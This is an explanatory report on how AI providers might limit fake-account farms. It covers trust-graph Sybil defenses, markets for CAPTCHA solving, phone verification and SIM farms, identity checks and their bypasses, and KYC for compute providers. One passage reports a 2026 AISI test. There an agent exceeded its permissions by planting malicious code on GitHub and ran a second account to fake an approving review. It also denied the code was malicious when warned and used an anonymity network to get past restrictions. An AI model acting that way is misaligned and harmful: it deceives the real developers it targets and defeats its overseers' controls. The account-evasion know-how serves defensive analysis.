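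Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fake accounts that had befriended many real users. Tuenti kept confidential their estimate of how many fakes SybilRank missed. They also excluded very new accounts, because genuine newcomers have few friends and look suspicious. That would be a serious gap for an AI provider, which most needs to judge an account when it is new.

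SybilRank did worse in a later test at Tuenti. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reported that only 43% of the 20,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. The result may have been lower because attackers had become better at befriending real people, or because the two teams prepared the data differently. The paper's own system, also called Íntegro, reached 95%. It predicts which real users are likely to accept a fake account's friend request and gives less weight to their friendships. Attackers can't control those users' habits, though they can change how their fake accounts behave.

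### Testing the assumptions

These defenses work only if honest people form one well-connected group and attackers have few links to it. Early evidence for the first condition was encouraging. Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal, each with about 900,000 people, and on a network of 106,000 researchers linked by joint publications. Routes of 10 to 15 steps were long enough for SybilLimit to work in all three. But Yu and colleagues had first removed people with few connections, the people a trust graph is most likely to reject by mistake.

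Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) found in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* that four such defenses, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, all in effect rank people by how well connected they are to a trusted starting person. In an artificial network of two 256-person communities, the defenses disagreed about the order within each community but all put the starting person's community first. An off-the-shelf algorithm for finding communities, not designed to catch Sybils, performed about as well as the specialised defenses.

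So a defense of this kind can mistake an honest person from another community for a Sybil. To measure the effect, Viswanath and colleagues rearranged the friendships in a network of 512 honest people so that it gradually split into two groups, without changing how many friends anyone had. They attached 256 Sybil identities through 40 links. As the split deepened, all four defenses became little better than guessing. Across eight real networks, the defenses tended to be less accurate where community structure was stronger (correlation −0.81).

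The attacker's choice of friends also matters. When Viswanath and colleagues let Sybil identities link to people close to the trusted starting person in a Facebook network of graduate students, the defenses began to rank Sybils above honest people, even though the number of attack edges had not changed. Cao and colleagues' SybilRank reduces both problems by spreading the initial trust over many communities, and it held up better than competing defenses in their own simulations of such an attack. Its accuracy still fell when the attacker got very close to a trusted account.

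*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* by Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) found less support for the second condition, that attackers have few links to honest people. They studied more than 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then the largest social network in China, and found that 80% had no links to other fake accounts. In the largest connected group, about 63,500 fake accounts had 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to normal users, or roughly 155 attack edges per account. Most of the links between fakes appeared to be accidental, because the attackers' software looked for popular users to befriend and some of those were other fakes.

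A change to the earlier example shows why this defeats SybilRank. Suppose the three Sybil identities drop one another as friends and each befriends a different one of Ben, Cara and Dev. After three rounds, each Sybil identity has 4.2 points per friend, the same as Ann, whose account the operator had confirmed as genuine.

The results from Tuenti and Renren don't necessarily conflict. Tuenti was invitation-only, so every fake account started with a link to whoever had invited it, and the fakes did form dense groups. Anyone could join Renren. Renren's users weren't especially careless. They accepted 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% from normal users, but the attackers made up for this by sending a great many requests. According to Boshmaf and colleagues, attackers could also connect fake accounts to 1,000 users for $26 or less, which is under three cents per attack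 edge.

SybilGuard's designers would object that they meant more trusted contacts than friends on Renren. Closer friendships would certainly be harder for attackers to obtain, but Yang and colleagues cite other researchers who found that networks of strong real-world ties don't mix fast. A provider may therefore have to choose between a graph of casual friendships, which attackers can enter easily, and a graph of close ones, which is too fragmented for the defenses to work well.

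Alvisi and colleagues propose an improved algorithm in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, but accept that a significant gap remains between the theory's assumptions and real attacks. Social networks have had success with signals other than the overall shape of the graph. Renren banned about 100,000 accounts in six months with a detector that looked mainly at how often an account sent friend requests, how many people accepted, and whether its friends knew one another. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a Facebook algorithm that detects new fake accounts after only a few friend requests, partly from how the recipients respond. Both use the graph as a record of behaviour, which is closer to detecting accounts that act together than to SybilGuard's idea of trust.

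### The graph an AI provider has

People don't usually befriend one another on an AI service, so a provider would have to build a trust graph from other data, such as payments, referrals and employers.

Payment records are the easiest to get, but customers pay the provider, not each other, so the main connections are between accounts that share a card or a billing address. An edge in SybilGuard represents a friendship and counts in an account's favour, because somebody else was willing to trust it, whereas a shared card suggests that the accounts have the same principal. Payment data is useful for linking accounts, but it can't show that an account with its own card belongs to a new person. Most honest customers would have no connections, and neither would an account farm that used a separate card for each account.

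A referral system, in which existing customers invite new ones, would give every account at least one connection. It is also Douceur's vouching rule with q set to one, so a single Sybil identity can bring in any number of others. Limiting invitations slows this but doesn't stop it. If each account can invite three people a month, one account can grow to 1,024 accounts in five months.

Referrals also produce a graph of the wrong shape. If each customer has one inviter, the graph is a tree, and cutting any link separates a whole branch. An honest customer who introduced a large university department would look much like an attacker who introduced a farm. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of earlier defenses based on who introduced whom. Referral records would still help after a ban, because the provider could check the banned account's inviter and everyone else that inviter had brought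 in. This would give customers some reason to invite carefully, but people who knew no existing customer couldn't join.

Employers seem more promising because they know who works for them and can vouch for their staff, but a provider can rely on a company's word only after checking the company itself, which again requires an authority. A graph alone doesn't distinguish a company's 40 employees, all using the same AI service and with no links to other customers, from 40 fake accounts run by one operator. A customer base made up of thousands of such isolated groups has about as much community structure as a network can have, and Viswanath and colleagues found the defenses nearly useless in networks with strong community structure.

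A provider could instead ask customers to link their social network accounts, or to name people who would vouch for them, as some proof-of-personhood schemes do. It would then hold a map of its customers' relationships, sensitive information that it does not need for answering their questions. People with few online friends would be at a disadvantage, and attackers could buy links on an open network for a few cents each.

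Trust graphs may suit a small professional community better than the general public. A provider that wanted to open a biology model only to researchers could use records of joint publications, where a false identity would need a real co-author or a forged paper. But SybilLimit accepted about 20 Sybils per attack edge in the test on a co-authorship network, twice as many as on the friendship networks. A graduate student with no publications would have no edges and would need another way to get access.

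## Sign-up checks and the market for fake accounts

Most online services have no record of who trusts whom. At sign-up, they look for things that are easy to get one of but hard to get a thousand of, such as a phone number or a payment card. Merchants sell ways past these checks in bulk, often openly, so their prices show roughly how much each check adds to the cost of an account.

### Paying people to solve puzzles

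A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading a line of distorted letters, meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It relies on human attention being scarce. One person can open ten accounts by hand in an evening, but would need months to open ten thousand.

An attacker can avoid this limit by hiring people to solve the puzzles. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested eight services in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that sold solutions for $1 to $20 per thousand. They sent one puzzle every five minutes, taken from 25 popular websites and from reCaptcha, which supplied puzzles to many other sites. Most tests ran for about four months. At seven of the eight services, 86–89% of answers were correct. The median response time was 14 seconds, so a sign-up page would rarely time out before the answer arrived.

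Solving puzzles takes little skill, so employers moved the work to places where people would do it for less. Job advertisements offered $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 and commonly 75 cents in 2010. The security company F5 tried the job itself, and its *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA* puts the pay at about $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

Software could solve some puzzles too, but at the time it couldn't compete with such low wages. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program costing $10,000 would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it became cheaper than people paid 50 cents per thousand. Few programs lasted that long, because a website could change its puzzle. After a blog reported a program that could solve reCaptcha's puzzles in December 2009, reCaptcha had replaced them by late January.

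A CAPTCHA costs an attacker a fraction of a cent, but it slows honest users down and keeps some of them out. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that audio puzzles, the usual alternative for blind people, were particularly hard, and that non-native English speakers were slower and less accurate on puzzles based on English. In a week's sample of 14 million puzzles from eBay, nearly 1% (up to 140,000) were audio.

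### Buying accounts to test the checks

A service can learn more about its own checks by buying the accounts that get past them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents, and merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day. Some merchants cheated their customers, including one that tried to sell the researchers the same thousand accounts three times.

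Accounts with a confirmed email address averaged $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without. Merchants could buy the email addresses from other merchants for about $5 per thousand, so the rest of the difference probably reflects the work of answering the confirmation messages.

Twitter also limited sign-ups by network address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If several came from one address, Twitter asked for a CAPTCHA. The merchants failed 92% of these challenges. Even the solving software of the time usually did better, and the researchers couldn't explain the high failure rate. But the merchants kept trying, and enough attempts succeeded to fill their orders.

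The Twitter merchants registered 79% of the accounts from different IP addresses, and the largest seller had an estimated 22,000 addresses available on a single day. The researchers believed that these belonged to hijacked computers around the world. The addresses changed constantly, which suggests that a seller like this could survive a takedown that removed much of its supply. Today, attackers can also rent home internet connections through residential proxy networks.

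A stricter limit per address would have affected many honest users. Thomas and colleagues counted how many accounts came from each address over the period of the study. A rule against ten or more accounts would have caught half of the addresses the merchants used, but also 27% of those used by legitimate customers. Mobile phone companies, universities and offices often put many users behind one address.

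Merchants also kept accounts in stock. The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one merchant's were nearly a year old. Twitter detected only 8% of the accounts that the researchers left idle after buying them. If an AI provider relaxes the low starting limits described earlier once an account is 20 days old, a merchant can get past them by holding accounts for that long before selling them. The provider would do better to count days of ordinary use or money spent.

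Thomas and colleagues used their purchases to identify several million other accounts from the same merchants, and Twitter closed 95% of them. The merchants' prices and delivery times hardly changed, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended on arrival. At a price of four cents per account, a buyer would have paid about 40 cents for each one that worked, unless the merchant replaced the suspended ones. A provider therefore can't judge its defenses by advertised prices alone.

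### Google's phone check

A new user passes a phone check by entering a code that the service sends to their number. The check relies on phone numbers costing money, and in 2013 it seemed to work much better than a CAPTCHA. Merchants in the Twitter study advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents without phone verification and for 45 cents to $1.50 with it.

In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues studied the market for phone-verified Google accounts. They bought 2,217 accounts from seven merchants for $85 to $500 per thousand. All the accounts worked on arrival, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month. They also examined 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

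During the study, the market price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30–40% after merchants found a supply of free numbers from internet phone services. Each number cost them little more than the price of solving a CAPTCHA. Accounts above 15 cents held their price, so the drop was probably no more than about six cents per account. Even so, between October and January, 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled had been verified with these free numbers.

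In January, Google blocked some internet phone numbers and limited others to one account each, along with numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices rose back to their earlier level but no higher. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the phone company that had supplied the numbers for 80% of the earlier accounts supplied only 12%. Merchants had moved partly to internet phone services that were new to Google, though some had also run into the new limits.

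The limit on Indian and Indonesian phone numbers shows how a measure against a dishonest minority can also restrict the honest majority. At the main phone companies affected by abuse in those countries, 91–99% of registrations were good. A family there that shared one phone could open only one account if its phone company was on Google's list.

*Identity Amortization*, which takes its phone prices from the Google study, notes that 58% of the abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a phone number. Some sites have since set stricter limits on reusing numbers. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023), which describes an experiment that involved opening accounts, reports that Amazon required a different number for each account, while Google allowed two accounts per number. Facebook blocked new accounts if the researchers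 opened several in quick succession.

These limits apply to phone numbers rather than people. Google's *Verify your account* tells users whose number has reached its limit to try one from a friend or relative. This helps honest people with a shared or recycled number, but it also means that anyone with eleven willing friends could verify twelve accounts without paying a merchant.

The Google study also found that merchants typically controlled a phone number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for at least a month. If a provider sent a second code a few weeks after sign-up, the merchant would have to keep the number or get it back. Honest users who had changed their number in the meantime would also fail this check.

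### What a phone check costs today

The market for phone verification has grown since then. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examined websites that publish text messages sent to disposable phone numbers, and found that people mostly used these sites to get around account checks. Messages related to creating fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook, banks and governments all sent codes to these numbers, where anyone could read them.

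The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) has tracked the price of paid verifications daily since 2024. It covers more than 500 platforms and nearly 200 countries and territories, using price lists from a few of the largest vendors. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one and 8 cents with a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

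Prices also vary by platform. Verifications cost an average of 8 cents for Meta, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. On the two messaging apps, other users can see which country a number comes from, so someone trying to influence an election needs local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where a fake account from one country works as well in another.

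AI companies are probably in the same position as Facebook. If a provider accepts phone numbers from many countries and gives every account the same access, an attacker can buy the cheapest numbers. The high price of Japanese numbers protects a provider only if it refuses numbers from countries where they are cheaper, which also shuts out those countries' honest residents.

COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications, and puts the typical price across platforms at about 50 cents. By this measure, the $2 account in the earlier calculations was fairly expensive. But a verification only gets an attacker through the phone check, and an account with paid access also needs a payment method. Attackers can also buy finished accounts. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* counted more than 100 new web domains that month whose sites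 offered verified or aged accounts, including accounts with cloud services.

Advertised prices can be misleading in this market too. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. They attributed much of the difference to the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap to buy in bulk, but many platforms recognise and block them, while numbers on physical SIM cards look much more like those of ordinary customers. Even at a 21% success rate, an attacker who had to pay for every failure would spend only about $1.24 per verified American account.

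Physical SIM cards cost more, but one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so vendors spread the cost over many sales. According to the Cambridge team, vendors recover the price of the card by selling verifications for popular apps such as Facebook and make their profit on the rest. An AI provider can limit a number to one account on its own service, but it can't stop the vendor from selling the same number for use on other platforms. Its phone check may therefore cost an attacker much less than the price of a SIM card.

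CyberScoop reports that Google plans to replace the codes it sends by text message with QR codes that users scan with their phones. Google wants to stop criminals from tricking people into revealing their codes. It will still verify phone numbers, so the change may not make extra accounts much more expensive.

### Laws against SIM farms

Vendors get their physical numbers from SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards in racks of equipment. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against them. The law was not in force when Cambridge published its results in December, so the average British price of 10 cents is a baseline for measuring its effect.

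Russia has banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others. By September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, so the law cut off one source of supply. But vendors based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries. If a platform treats all countries alike, the loss of Russian numbers at 8 cents matters little, because buyers can use British ones for 10 cents. National laws would raise the price much more if several of the cheapest countries acted together.

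The Japanese and Australian prices suggest that rules on who can buy a SIM card work, at least within one country. Such rules also make it harder for people without identity documents to get a phone, which affects far more of their lives than access to an AI model does.

### Cards and devices

A payment card is harder to get in bulk than a phone number because cards usually come from banks, which generally check their customers. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to verify people online, prices a fake card at $25 to $300. Even the low end is about a hundred times the price of an American phone verification. These are listed prices, and a bank may cancel a card before the buyer can use it.

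Card checks exclude people without bank accounts, many teenagers, and people in countries whose cards the provider doesn't accept. They also give the provider a record of the customer's name and payments. A company that charges for access needs a payment method anyway, so the check adds little burden for paying customers. Requiring a card for free accounts would add much more, because many of the users who can't pay are likely to use those accounts.

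Services also check the device used to sign up. A device fingerprint combines details such as screen size, browser version and installed fonts, which together may be distinctive enough to recognise a returning machine. Fingerprinting relies on the attacker having few devices, or few convincing imitations of them. It is hard to say how much it adds to the price of an account, since buyers usually pay for the finished account. According to the Cambridge team, some platforms use fingerprinting to spot failed sign-ups and then ban the network address.

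Honest users provide a fingerprint without having to do anything, and most don't know they have given one. This makes the check convenient but intrusive. It can also make mistakes. Two students using the same library computer may look like one person, and someone whose browser hides the details used in the fingerprint for privacy may look suspicious.

### Adding up the checks

The table applies these prices to the cost formula's bulk extraction job, which needs 6,111 accounts over 90 days. It assumes that every account passes each check once and that the provider allows one account per phone number and per card. The address rental price comes from the Google study.

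| Check | Market price | Cost for 6,111 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | $1–2 per thousand (2010) | $6–12 |
| Email confirmation | $17 per thousand (2012–13) | $104 |
| Network address | $250 a month for 15,000–30,000 addresses (2014) | $750 |
| Phone, American number | $0.26 (2024–25) | $1,589 |
| Phone, Japanese number | $4.93 (2024–25) | $30,127 |
| Payment card | $25–300 (2023) | $153,000–1.83 million |

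With American phone numbers, the first four checks together add about $2,500, or 40 cents per account. The prices come from different years and leave out failed attempts, so the true cost could easily be several times higher. It would still be small compared with the $100,000 the attacker in that example pays for the model's answers.

Only the card check might make the job unprofitable. If the answers are worth $1 million to the attacker, the $100,000 payment leaves $900,000 for accounts. The attacker then breaks even at about $147 per account, which is within the price range for a fake card. For the task divided among twelve accounts, passing the first four checks costs about $5 in total. Adding the card check would raise the total to between $300 and $3,600, which a determined attacker might well pay.

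The cheap checks do stop careless and casual abuse. Someone who wants a second free account may give up when the service asks for another phone number, and a simple program that submits the same form ten thousand times will fail. These checks also force large operators to buy or rent what they need in bulk, which gives the provider something to trace. Thomas and colleagues could recognise millions of fake Twitter accounts partly because the merchants had automated their sign-ups and named the accounts in regular patterns.

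Adding more checks also excludes more honest people, because each check tends to exclude a different group. If five checks each turned away a different 1% of honest newcomers, the service would lose 5% of them. An attacker who fails a check can try again with another number or address, but an honest person with one phone and no bank card has no other number or card to try.

### When an AI agent opens the accounts

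AI can now do some of the work that merchants used to pay people to do. Free CAPTCHA solutions would hardly change the price, saving the attacker in the table at most $12. But AI weakens the defense that Motoyama and colleagues described, in which a website changed its puzzle and made the old solving program useless. A general-purpose model that can work out how to solve a new puzzle doesn't need a developer to rebuild it each time.

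AI could save more on the rest of the work. The Cambridge researchers found that small vendors still create some accounts by hand and maintain them until they are sold. Each account may need a believable profile, some ordinary activity, and perhaps replies to questions from the platform. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps, could do this for many accounts at once.

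An incident in July 2026 showed that agents may create fake identities even without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a cybersecurity challenge. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

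In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent opened one account to submit the code and another to pose as a human reviewer who approved it. When someone warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it from the first account and planned to post support from the second a few minutes later, so that the two would seem independent.

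Sign-up checks evidently didn't prevent this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent got past them using an anonymity network. AISI says more generally that the agent used the network to bypass some of GitHub's restrictions, and that this traffic set off AISI's own alarm. The attack failed because a human maintainer of the project refused to accept the code.

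The agent also left public instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and some of those agents found and reused its accounts. AISI was running all the agents, but nobody there had wanted the accounts. A provider that traced such accounts to their principal might therefore find an organisation that did not know it had them.

AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. The agent opened a handful of accounts, which is very different from opening thousands, but a handful is enough to divide a task and was enough here to fake an independent review.

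An agent creating thousands of accounts would still need phone numbers and payment cards. As labour becomes cheaper, numbers and cards make up more of the price of an account, so providers have more reason to rely on them and less reason to rely on CAPTCHAs. This would shift the burden from people who struggle with CAPTCHAs to people who have no phone or bank card of their own.

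## Identity documents and know-your-customer checks

Most people have only a few government identity documents and can't easily get more, so a document check should make extra accounts much harder to obtain than a phone check does. The provider also learns the customer's name. Banks have used know-your-customer (KYC) checks for decades, and AI companies now ask some of their users for the same documents.

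### How a remote check works

The user first photographs an identity document with a phone, and software reads the name, date of birth and document number from the image. Companies often buy this service from a contractor, as Anthropic does from Persona Identities. According to *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, OpenAI also uses Persona to check users' ages.

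The software then tests whether the document is authentic, for example by comparing its layout with that of genuine documents and looking for signs that the camera is pointing at a screen. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, ryanlldridge, failed the check after photographing an ID displayed on a screen, not knowing that this would count against them, and could not try again.

Next, a face match compares the portrait on the document with a selfie. Whoever runs the check decides how similar the two must be. A lenient setting lets more impostors through, while a strict one rejects more genuine users, such as someone whose passport photo is nine years old.

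A face match alone might accept a printed photo of the document's owner, so a liveness test checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Huxiu describes ChatGPT users having to turn their heads and blink.

The last step is a duplicate search for other accounts verified with the same document or face. A company that only wants to know its customers' names can skip this step.

The contractor usually keeps the images and reports the result. Persona holds the documents and selfies of Anthropic's users. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform when it needs to, but says it does not copy them. According to Huxiu, OpenAI learns from its age checks only that the user is an adult.

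These checks are cheap for a company with paying customers. Stripe, a payments company, has charged $1.50 to check a document and a selfie. But at that price, verifying a hundred million free users would cost $150 million.

Identity checks also wrongly reject some honest users. In a study published in 2024, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people. One system wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, at similar rates across demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants.

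### One person, several accounts

A passport check doesn't limit a person to one account unless the provider also searches for duplicates. This search also lets the provider find all of a person's accounts and close them after one violation.

The simplest search for duplicate accounts checks whether a document number has already been used. It costs little to run and produces few false alarms, but someone with a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card can register once with each.

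Under OpenAI's first rule, each ID could verify only one API organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). One document could still verify about four organisations a year, and three documents about twelve. In the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a user who had verified a personal account could not verify their business account, which they needed more. Someone replied that they should use a different ID or wait 90 days.

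According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can currently verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block the access of anyone who attempts more. Huxiu still reported the 90-day rule in June 2026, so OpenAI probably changed it recently.

To enforce this rule, OpenAI has to recognise a person who comes back with a different document, but its help page doesn't explain how. Matching names and dates of birth would catch many of them, though strangers sometimes share both. The new rule is also harder on honest customers, because the user in the forum thread could no longer solve the problem by waiting.

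A provider could instead check whether a newcomer's face matches an existing user's, which works whatever document the person shows. But the software has to compare each newcomer with every existing user, so even rare errors add up. With ten million verified users, software that wrongly matches two strangers once in a billion comparisons will match about 1% of honest newcomers to somebody else. At one error in ten million comparisons, that rises to 63%.

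These mistakes would affect some people more than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. Proof-of-personhood schemes that scan the body have the same problem, even though they don't require anyone's name.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic ask for documents

OpenAI may require identity verification, business verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features or models. An individual needs an unexpired, physical, government-issued document with a photo. A business gives its registered name and address, describes its activities or intended use of OpenAI, and supplies official documents. OpenAI may compare these with registration or tax records and screen the business for risk.

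A customer who fails the check can keep using whatever they already had access to. The check therefore protects particular models and features, and an attacker who can achieve their goal with an unrestricted model may never have to verify an account. OpenAI can also ask ordinary users for documents to confirm that they are eligible for its services. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company does this occasionally and makes no exceptions.

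Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. Its page *Identity verification on Claude* gives three occasions for a request: access to "certain capabilities", routine platform integrity checks, and other safety or compliance measures. It does not list the capabilities. Anthropic later added business verification, which also requires ID from the person acting for the organisation. Neither version of the page sets a limit on how many accounts one person may verify.

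Occasional checks can still raise an attacker's costs. Suppose the provider in the earlier bulk extraction example also asks 1% of accounts for identity documents each day, and the attacker abandons any account that gets a request. The attacker then needs about 7,100 accounts instead of 6,111. The extra accounts add about $2,000 in costs at $2 each, or about $200,000 at $200 each.

Most customers of AI models don't go through a full KYC check. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that four vendors, including AWS, Anthropic and Google, identify their API customers and keep records that trace requests to an account. It distinguishes this from the KYC regulators require of banks. After an incident, such a vendor would know which account sent a request, but might know much less about the person behind it.

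### What happened at banks

Banks have far more experience than AI companies with people who profit from passing an identity check. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports that financial institutions filed in 2021, or 42%, concerned the abuse of identity and involved $212 billion. The reports describe suspicions, not proven frauds, but they show that identity checks have not made the problem rare.

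Some criminals create a synthetic identity by combining real details, such as a child's Social Security number, with a false name. They then build up a credit history for it, so a bank that checks an application against credit records may find a match. In a 2019 paper, the Federal Reserve cited an industry estimate that conventional fraud models missed 85–95% of likely synthetic identities.

A document and selfie check makes it harder to use an invented identity, because the invented person needs a document and a face. Business checks may be more vulnerable, because even a shell company has real official records.

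Some people use forged documents. In February 2024, the news site 404 Media reported on a service that sold images of fake IDs for $15, and used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Searching for duplicate document numbers doesn't catch these forgeries either, because the forger can put a new number on every image. A provider could ask the issuing government whether the number is real, but many governments don't offer that check to private companies.

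Liveness tests can also be fooled. They often catch an attacker who holds a photo up to the camera, but they may miss an injection attack, in which the attacker feeds a fabricated video into the software in place of the camera's picture. FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 that reports of suspected deepfakes (convincing AI-made images, audio or video of people) had been rising since 2023. Many described altered or generated identity documents. The provider can check that the video comes from the phone's camera, but this tends to exclude people with old or unusual devices.

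An attacker can avoid forgery by hiring someone with a genuine document. CertiK, a cryptocurrency security company, reported in 2022 that some people would complete a KYC check on a stranger's behalf for as little as $8. The document is authentic, the face matches and a live person is present, so the hired person correctly passes every test, but the provider has verified someone other than the person who will use the account.

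At $8 per person, passing the check 6,111 times would cost about $49,000. The price per person is much higher than that of a phone check, but far below the roughly $147 per account at which the bulk extraction job stops being profitable. An attacker who divided a task among twelve accounts would pay $96.

These prices understate how well the check works against large jobs. If the provider searches reliably for duplicates, the attacker needs 6,111 different people and loses one with every ban. Recruiting so many people creates witnesses, and any who are identified may cooperate with investigators. If the attacker can find only 50 people a day, the supply limit described earlier could also stretch the job to years.

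### Keeping the documents

To search for duplicates, the provider or its contractor must store some data from every check. Keeping a banned person out requires storing that data after the account has closed. A coded form of the document number takes little space and reveals little if the key stays secret. A face search requires a stored description of each person's face, and people can't change their faces if that description is stolen.

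Contractors can add to the risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an attacker had broken into a customer service contractor's systems and may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Users had submitted the images to appeal decisions about their age. Appeals are hard to keep private because a human reviewer usually has to see the document.

Specialist identity companies also make mistakes. 404 Media reported in 2024 that login details for AU10TIX, which verified users for TikTok, Uber and X, had been online for more than a year. Those login details could have given an outsider access to people's identity documents.

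Anthropic says it does not train models on the data and that it sets the limits on how long Persona keeps it. The April page allowed Persona to use the data to verify users and to improve its fraud prevention. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users were worried about storage and other uses. Contracts can restrict a contractor's deliberate use of the data, but the harm at Discord came from theft.

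A breach at an AI provider could also expose what people tell chatbots about their health, work and private lives, and Huxiu warns that identity checks tie those conversations to a legal identity. Storing the identity documents separately, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the company still has to know which account passed the check.

### People who can't pass

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Many are children, who would not be customers anyway, and many of the adults have poor internet access. Some people in rich countries also lack usable documents. A 2021 survey for the British government found that 98% of people in Great Britain had some form of photo ID, but only 91% had one that was in date and still looked like them.

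Both OpenAI and Anthropic reject expired documents, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement card may have no acceptable document. OpenAI says staff can't override a result or explain a particular decision. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still fail.

Excluding people who lack valid documents does limited harm while companies check only some users and some capabilities. It would do much more harm if every chat account required a passport. Some people with valid documents would also stay away, such as a journalist who doesn't want a record linking their name to their questions.

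### Checks on computing providers

A person can train a model, or run a freely downloadable one, without an account at any AI company, but they still need powerful chips, which most people rent from a cloud provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to run KYC checks on customers who use very large amounts of computing power. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify those customers, and Chinese organisations could rent chips they were not allowed to import.

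Egan and Heim argue that cloud access is easier to control than chips because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. The company also measures each customer's use for billing, so it can apply the checks only to customers above a threshold. They add that the checks should confirm that a legal entity is behind each account, in case an AI system tries to rent computing power for itself. The agent that opened its own accounts during AISI's test makes this concern less remote than it was in 2023.

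*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies identify customers, keep records, verify what kind of work each customer is doing and refuse service to those who break the rules. The companies can often tell from technical data they already hold whether a customer is training a model or running one, without reading the customer's code. Checking what data went into the training would require much more intrusive access.

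Such a scheme has its own Sybil problem, because a customer can avoid being reported by splitting work among cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates a customer's computing use in the usual way, by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of it used, the running time and the number of chips. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that speed, for a total of about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the reporting threshold is 10²⁵, a single company handling all the work would have to report it. If the customer divides the work equally among four companies, each handles about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations and none has to report it.

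*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that cloud companies would probably have to share information about their customers to prevent this. Egan and Heim also call for cloud companies to collaborate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one company can also split its work among several countries. Splitting a single training run is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to split, since each conversation can go to a different data centre.

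Heim and colleagues accept that a scheme in one country could drive AI work to countries with weaker rules and make US providers less competitive abroad. Their proposal also excludes services that provide ready-made models. Even a perfect version would therefore do little about account farms at OpenAI or Anthropic, though it might catch someone who rented chips to train a large model on the copied answers.

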